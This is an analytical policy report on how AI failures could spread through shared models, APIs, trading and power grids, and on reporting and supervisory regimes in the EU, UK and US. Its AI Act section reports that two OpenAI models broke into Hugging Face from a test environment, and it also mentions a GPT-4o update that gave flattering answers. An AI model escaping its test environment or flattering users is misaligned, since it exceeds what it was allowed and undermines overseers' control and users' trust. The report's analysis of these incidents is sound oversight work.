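Better reports would help, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. Their study of nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, suggests that people are less willing to report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation solves this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports. Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many groups, since no single group sees everything. For example, after an AI failure, the provider would know what changed in the model but would need its customers to report which services stopped.

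By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that the European and Californian rules mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. Gomez and colleagues would require an immediate international response to a few such events, much as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

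They also criticise thresholds that count each incident separately. California's law sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI outage that cost 4,000 firms $100,000 each in lost sales would meet neither. The EU's rules for financial firms set much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption, and require firms to combine related incidents with the same cause.

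Gomez and colleagues applied their eight criteria to ten cases. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers had reached an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. The exposure had done limited harm, so a threshold based on damage would probably have missed it. But Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria and judged the ten cases themselves, so their test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in regular use.

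Even with a well-chosen threshold, reports would usually come too late to stop a fast cascade. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but CrowdStrike's update spread in 78 minutes or less. International reports could help with slow failures, such as the SolarWinds intrusion, and help prevent repeats. For faster failures, providers and customers need direct contacts and permission to act before governments meet.

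### When approval costs more than it saves

Requiring a person's approval slows down a rescue as well as a mistake. Suppose a system detects a possible failure and can either stop the service at once or wait for approval. Let q be the chance that the failure is real, L the harm it does per minute, and d the delay in minutes. Let F be the harm from an unnecessary stop, and c the share of unnecessary stops that the person would prevent. If the person always approves a necessary stop, stopping automatically does less harm on average when

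q × L × d > (1 − q) × c × F

If q = 0.5, approval takes ten minutes, an unnecessary stop costs $5 million and the reviewer prevents 80% of unnecessary stops, then requiring approval saves $2 million on average. If the failure costs $1 million a minute, the delay costs $5 million on average, so the automatic stop is better. At $100,000 a minute, the delay costs only $500,000, so requiring approval is better. But if automation bias reduces the share of unnecessary stops that the reviewer prevents to 20%, approval also saves only $500,000 and no longer has an advantage. Approval is worth even less if the reviewer sometimes rejects correct warnings, as people often did in the West Point study.

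Automatic stops therefore suit fast failures with a clear signal, if stopping does little harm. Trading halts usually meet these conditions. Automatically shutting down a hospital's records system does not, because an unnecessary shutdown could endanger patients. Automatically treating patients based on a warning like the sepsis model's would be worse, since 88 of every 100 patients treated would not have sepsis.

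Automation can also shorten the steps before a decision and leave the decision to people. In a trial at four stroke centres, software detected blocked arteries in brain scans and alerted the whole team through a messaging app. Among 243 treated patients, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner with the software, and doctors still decided whom to treat.

People usually have more time to use their judgement when restarting a service than when stopping it. At OpenAI in March 2026, someone might have prevented the disruption by checking the queued changes before the circuit breaker released them. The Mississippi hospital took its systems offline quickly, then tested them to make sure they were safe to use.

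## Which points would carry an AI failure fastest, and who could find out?

An automatic stop or a careful reviewer protects only the place where someone puts it. A regulator who can place only a few such safeguards needs to know where an AI failure would spread fastest. There is no established ranking of software updates, model APIs, base models, automated trading and power grids by this measure. But a regulator could adapt the methods engineers use on power grids and get some of the numbers from past incidents.

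### A search in six steps

1. Map the dependencies, including the suppliers behind each supplier.
2. Choose one type of failure, such as an outage or wrong output.
3. Estimate which parts would fail together, through a common cause or a cascade.
4. Compare the time the failure needs to spread with the response time.
5. Check whether users have a substitute and whether anyone can undo the harm.
6. Repeat the search for other types of failure and other operating conditions.

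*The AI Resilience Gap* recommends a similar exercise for a single financial firm. The firm lists its AI services, ranks them by how important and how replaceable they are, and plans how to work without each one. It also sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can accept. Firms usually state this limit in hours of downtime. A model that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse never exceeds that limit, so the firm also needs a limit on wrong answers.

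A regulator can combine firms' lists to find what many of them share, which no single firm's list can show. Suppose a regulator does this for 40 insurers. The largest software supplier serves nine of them, none of which has a substitute, and 28 use products built on the same base model. The model can be the worse chokepoint, depending on when and how it fails. If it goes down on an ordinary day, 20 of the 28 switch to a backup and eight cannot pay claims. After a severe storm, claims triple and the backup has room for only ten of the 20, so 18 insurers stop paying. If the model gives wrong answers instead of going down, no backup takes over and the fault reaches all 28.

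The software supplier is the worst point of failure on an ordinary day, but only by a margin of one insurer. The shared model is much worse after a storm or when its answers are wrong, so a regulator who tested only outages on ordinary days would protect the wrong supplier.

The regulator should not assume that different uses of AI fail separately. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research found a shared technology can expose firms to the same risks even when one uses it for credit scoring and another for managing investments.

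Response time depends partly on how often a monitor takes readings. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give an example with invented numbers. A faulty trading agent starts to borrow too much and will exceed its limit in 20 seconds. Its monitor needs about 35 readings on average to distinguish the fault from normal variation. At ten readings a second, it detects the fault in 3.5 seconds. At one reading every 30 seconds, it needs more than 17 minutes, however accurate each reading is. To detect the fault before the agent exceeds its limit, the monitor must take roughly two readings a second.

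Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, also prove that monitoring cannot lower the risk of an action that is both instant and irreversible, so the only remedy is to take away the agent's ability to perform it. The proof assumes that nobody can intercept the action, but designers can sometimes make interception possible by slowing the action down. For example, a bank that holds large payments for an hour can cancel them during that hour.

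### Five candidates compared

The table applies the search to one well-documented case for each candidate. Measured figures come from records or companies' own estimates, and modelled figures from simulations or calculations. The CrowdStrike update, the Flash Crash and the blackout in Spain and Portugal did not begin with an AI fault, so the last column adds evidence about AI.

| Candidate and case | Reach | Time to spread | Response time | Time to recover | Evidence about AI |
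|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates (CrowdStrike, 2024) | About 8.5 million computers (measured) | 78 minutes or less (measured) | 78 minutes (measured) | 10 days for about 99% (measured) | Over 119,000 downloads of malicious LiteLLM versions (measured) |
| Model APIs (Claude, September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown, probably seconds | Just under 3 hours (measured) | Unknown for customers | claude.ai down for about 13 hours in 90 days (measured) |
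| Base models (GPT-4o update, 2025) | Up to 500 million weekly users (measured) | About a day (measured) | About 3 days to the first fix (measured) | Unknown for users | Two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% to 60% of the time (measured) |
| Automated trading (Flash Crash, 2010) | US share market (measured) | 15 minutes (measured) | 13 minutes to the automatic pause (measured) | Under 30 minutes for most prices (measured) | AI advisers deepened a replay of the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points (modelled) |
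| Power grids (Spain and Portugal, 2025) | Both mainland grids (measured) | 27 seconds (measured) | Too slow to prevent collapse (measured) | Under 16 hours for Spain's high-voltage network (measured) | To match the loss of July 2026, a fault would have to stop the computers in two-thirds of PJM's large data centres (modelled) |

This comparison is only illustrative because it uses famous cases, which show how bad each candidate has been, not how bad it usually is. The table also gives reach in computers, users and countries, and converting these to a single unit would require deciding how much each matters.

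### How the order changes

If reach matters most, base models rank first, because one update could affect up to 500 million weekly users. The blackout affected well over 50 million people, and the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million computers. But most ChatGPT users probably got a few flattering answers and came to no harm, so the blackout would rank first by the number of people seriously affected. Model APIs could rank almost anywhere, because nobody has counted the businesses that stop when one fails.

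Ranked by speed, power grids come first. Model APIs are probably second, since a product can fail at its next request, followed by trading, software updates and base models. But a failure that takes a day to spread can still be too fast for people to contain. The GPT-4o update spread in about a day and the first fix took about three, so OpenAI, like the grid operators during the blackout, could not respond before the failure spread.

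Software updates rank highest for lasting harm among the cases with a known recovery time. Repairs after the CrowdStrike update took ten days, and The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) puts the banking sector's losses at $1.15 billion. Base models could rank highest or lowest. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o, but a wrong decision can stay in effect after the software behind it is replaced. People lost their visas after ETS's voice-recognition software wrongly flagged English tests.

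The order also depends on how often an AI fault would trigger each failure. Model APIs fail regularly, while no AI fault is known to have caused a large blackout. Suppose a large blackout does 1,000 times as much harm as an API outage, and there are ten API outages a year. One AI-caused blackout per century would then do as much harm as all the API outages in that century. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower.

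### When two weak points meet

Sharing a model and letting it act automatically can do far more harm together than either does alone. Suppose a flaw makes a shared model wrongly approve 1% of payments, and nobody stops it for 24 hours. If each firm using the model handles 1,000 payments an hour, the model will wrongly approve 240 payments at each firm.

- If one firm uses the model and pays automatically, it makes 1,000 × 0.01 × 24 = 240 wrong payments.
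- If 500 firms share the model, but clerks catch 90% of the errors, the firms make 12,000 wrong payments.
- If 500 firms share the model and all pay automatically, they make 120,000.

The combination is almost ten times as bad as the other two cases added together, because the number of firms multiplies the errors that get through at each one. The wrong answers may also go unnoticed for a day, while each wrong payment leaves within seconds.

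The CrowdStrike incident had this structure, because an automatic update triggered a flaw that had been harmless until then. Kohli's simulated market also gives some support, since a faulty model did less damage when it served fewer clients, and restricting automatic trading limited the market's fall even when every provider made the same error. A regulator can therefore reduce the damage by limiting how many clients share a model or by slowing the automatic action, and slowing the action is often easier than replacing the model.

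Counterexamples include Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million through automatic action at one firm with no shared model, and power grids, which can collapse within seconds without AI. The evidence supports ranking a shared model combined with automatic action above either one alone, and probably above a brief API outage. It does not show that this combination is more dangerous than a weakness in a power grid, because nobody has measured an AI failure on that scale.

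### Who holds the data?

AI companies, their customers and software suppliers each have only part of the information needed to trace how an AI failure would spread. An AI company knows who pays for its API but may not know whether a customer uses the answers to sort letters or approve payments. The customer knows this but may not know which model its software supplier has chosen. The supplier knows the model but not which other firms would compete for the same backup.

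The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without telling the developer. In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee argues for American alternatives, but open-weight models from any country are hard to track. If researchers found a serious flaw in any widely downloaded model, its developer could not warn every user or repair every copy.

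The EU has something close to a map of the technology suppliers its financial sector depends on. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a Register of Information on its contracts for technology services. The register also covers important subcontractors and how easily the firm could replace a supplier of critical services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors collected these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most.

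In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 critical suppliers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), these include cloud companies, data centres, network operators and providers of specialised financial technology. A supervisor can demand information from them, inspect them, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. Financial firms remain responsible for their own backups.

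None of the 19 is a dedicated AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that on 2 December officials said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list and rent out AI models through their clouds, so the supervisors may already see part of the dependence on AI. But they would miss much of the risk if they checked only whether the clouds stay online.

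DORA has other limits. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists exemptions for suppliers that serve only one country or only companies in their own group. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. A register of contracts also does not show what happens during a failure. For example, two insurers may name the same backup supplier without knowing whether it could serve both at once.

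The register complements incident reports well because a regulator with both can check whether the suppliers that look critical in the register are the ones whose failures spread. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### Britain's list of critical suppliers

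The UK's critical third parties regime takes a similar approach. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

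Oversight of the first four companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) began on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Oversight covers only specific systemic services at each company, and the government expects the list to stay short (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Like the EU's list, it contains no dedicated AI developer.

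A short list allows close attention to each supplier, but it cannot replace a search for hidden dependencies. A little-known gateway that connects hundreds of banks to several AI models might matter more than a famous company that those banks could easily replace. Both regimes also cover only finance, so a base model that hospitals, water companies and banks all use could look minor in financial records and still be a chokepoint for the country.

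*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report urging the US government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with the national cybersecurity agency in charge. The designation would give AI companies access to federal help, but mapping where a failure would spread fastest would also require data on who depends on those companies and for what.

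### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act covers AI models in every sector but concentrates on the models. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

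The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict access to it. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that firms building on a base model can now complain if its developer gives them inadequate technical documentation. Such complaints could help firms fill gaps in their own maps.

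These powers do not ensure that a service keeps running. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that a firm can depend on a model that is accurate, fair and well documented, and still have no substitute for it. The Act counts serious disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if the disruption is irreversible, so an outage that stopped thousands of firms for three hours might fall outside that part of the definition.

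*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Regulators could therefore overlook a small model that runs in much of a country's critical infrastructure and concentrate on a large one that few people use. The paper would have regulators also consider the scale of harm, harm to groups and institutions, irreversibility, and connections that let a failure spread.

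Their approach is closer to the search described above because it includes several models failing together and models built into platforms or public institutions. It would be harder to apply, though. A regulator can check a computing threshold with one number from the developer, but would need data from thousands of users to measure how deeply a model is embedded. The threshold could still help regulators decide which developers to ask first.

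Incident reporting under the Act is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, in a later case, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. It adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one.

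The AI Office has started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses, which could reveal more about where firms depend on AI, do not apply until December 2027.

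### Does a shared supplier attract attackers?

An accidental fault does not choose its location, but an attacker does. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can strike either one firm directly or a supplier that many firms share. The supplier has better defences, and an attack on it brings a greater risk of punishment. But it also does harm at every firm that depends on the supplier. The attacker prefers the supplier when the number of dependent firms is greater than

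K = (C + a × v)/(a × m)

Here C is the extra cost of attacking the supplier, including the risk of punishment, and a is how much the attacker values each unit of harm. The harm from attacking one firm directly is v, and the harm to each dependent firm from an attack on the supplier is m.

Suppose C = 95, a = 1, v = 5 and m = 1. Then K is 100, so the supplier becomes the preferred target once more than 100 firms depend on it. If better defences and law enforcement double C, the threshold rises to 195. If the attacker values harm ten times as much, it falls to 14.5, so 15 firms are enough.

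In an extension of the model, the attacker puts more effort into the supplier as its customer base grows, which makes a successful attack more likely. Doubling the number of dependent firms doubles both the probability of a successful attack and the harm it does, so the expected harm quadruples, until the probability reaches its maximum. The probability of an accidental fault stays the same, so its expected harm only doubles.

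This gives regulators, who can require defences that raise C, a reason to supervise shared suppliers directly. Nagaraj and Lee also show that firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention, since each ignores the harm its weakness can do to others.

The numbers in the model are illustrative, and the result depends on the attacker's costs staying fixed as the supplier grows. But a larger supplier can afford more security staff. If the cost of attacking it rises quickly enough with each new customer, the supplier may never become the preferred target. Nobody has measured whether this happens with AI companies. The SolarWinds intruders did choose a supplier with thousands of customers, but one case isn't enough to establish how quickly the cost would have to rise to make attackers prefer other targets.

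In this model, the absence of a catastrophic attack so far is weak evidence of safety. Most attackers want money and prefer easier targets, so the record mainly reflects their choices. We can learn little from it about the rare attacker who wants to cause as much disruption as possible.

### Should anyone publish the map?

A list of the places where a failure spreads fastest would help both the people who protect them and anyone who wanted to attack them. The United States faced this problem in March 2014, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a confidential study of the power grid by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The newspaper did not name the sites, but it reported the study's finding that losing nine of the country's roughly 55,000 substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout.

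FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, condemned the publication of sensitive information about the grid. The Energy Department's inspector general later concluded that FERC should have classified at least some of the material. Although the article gave no names, readers learned from it that a very short list existed, which could encourage an attacker to look for it.

The study itself stayed secret, so independent engineers could not check its assumptions. Alarming findings about grids can be wrong. Hines and colleagues could challenge Wang and Rong's warning about lightly loaded nodes because Wang and Rong had published it. If FERC's study contained a similar mistake, utilities might have protected the wrong substations.

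The government's main response began a few days before the article appeared, when FERC ordered mandatory security standards after a 2013 gun attack on a California substation and press coverage of it. The resulting rules require grid owners to identify their critical sites, have an outside organisation check the assessment and keep the details confidential, so independent review does not always require publication.

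The case for secrecy is strongest when a weakness is hard to find and slow to repair. Finding the critical substations required detailed data and a model of power flows, and replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. A published list would save an attacker much of the work and stay useful for a long time. Secrecy can also make reports more honest, because a firm may hide its lack of a backup if customers and competitors will read about it. Publishing a bank's weak points could start the panic the regulator wanted to prevent.

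Publishing information about AI dependencies is more useful where users can act on it. An insurer cannot choose a more independent backup if it does not know that both its suppliers use the same base model. Publication also lets researchers correct mistakes and makes it harder for suppliers to delay repairs. AI dependencies often change faster than power grids, so a leaked map would lose some of its value within months, though a regulator's own map would go out of date just as quickly.

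Publishing the weak points could tell attackers something new, though some argue that attackers will work them out anyway. Nagaraj and Lee assume in their model that the attacker knows the defender's design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography. This is sensible when planning defences, which should not rely on secrecy. It cannot settle whether to publish, because it assumes that attackers already know what publication might reveal.

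The EU and the UK already publish the names of their critical suppliers. In the UK, the names are public by law because the Treasury designates suppliers through regulations, as JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation* explains. An attacker would learn little from the names of the largest cloud companies. It would be much more dangerous to publish a list of firms without a working backup, or of pairs of services whose joint failure would overload a third.

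A regulator could publish its method, the totals and the names of large suppliers, and share the weaknesses only with those who can fix them. Information shared in confidence can still leak, as details of the PHP flaws did before the fix. The risk is smaller if each firm receives only what concerns it. For example, the regulator could tell an insurer that its main and backup suppliers share a base model without revealing anything about the other 39 insurers.
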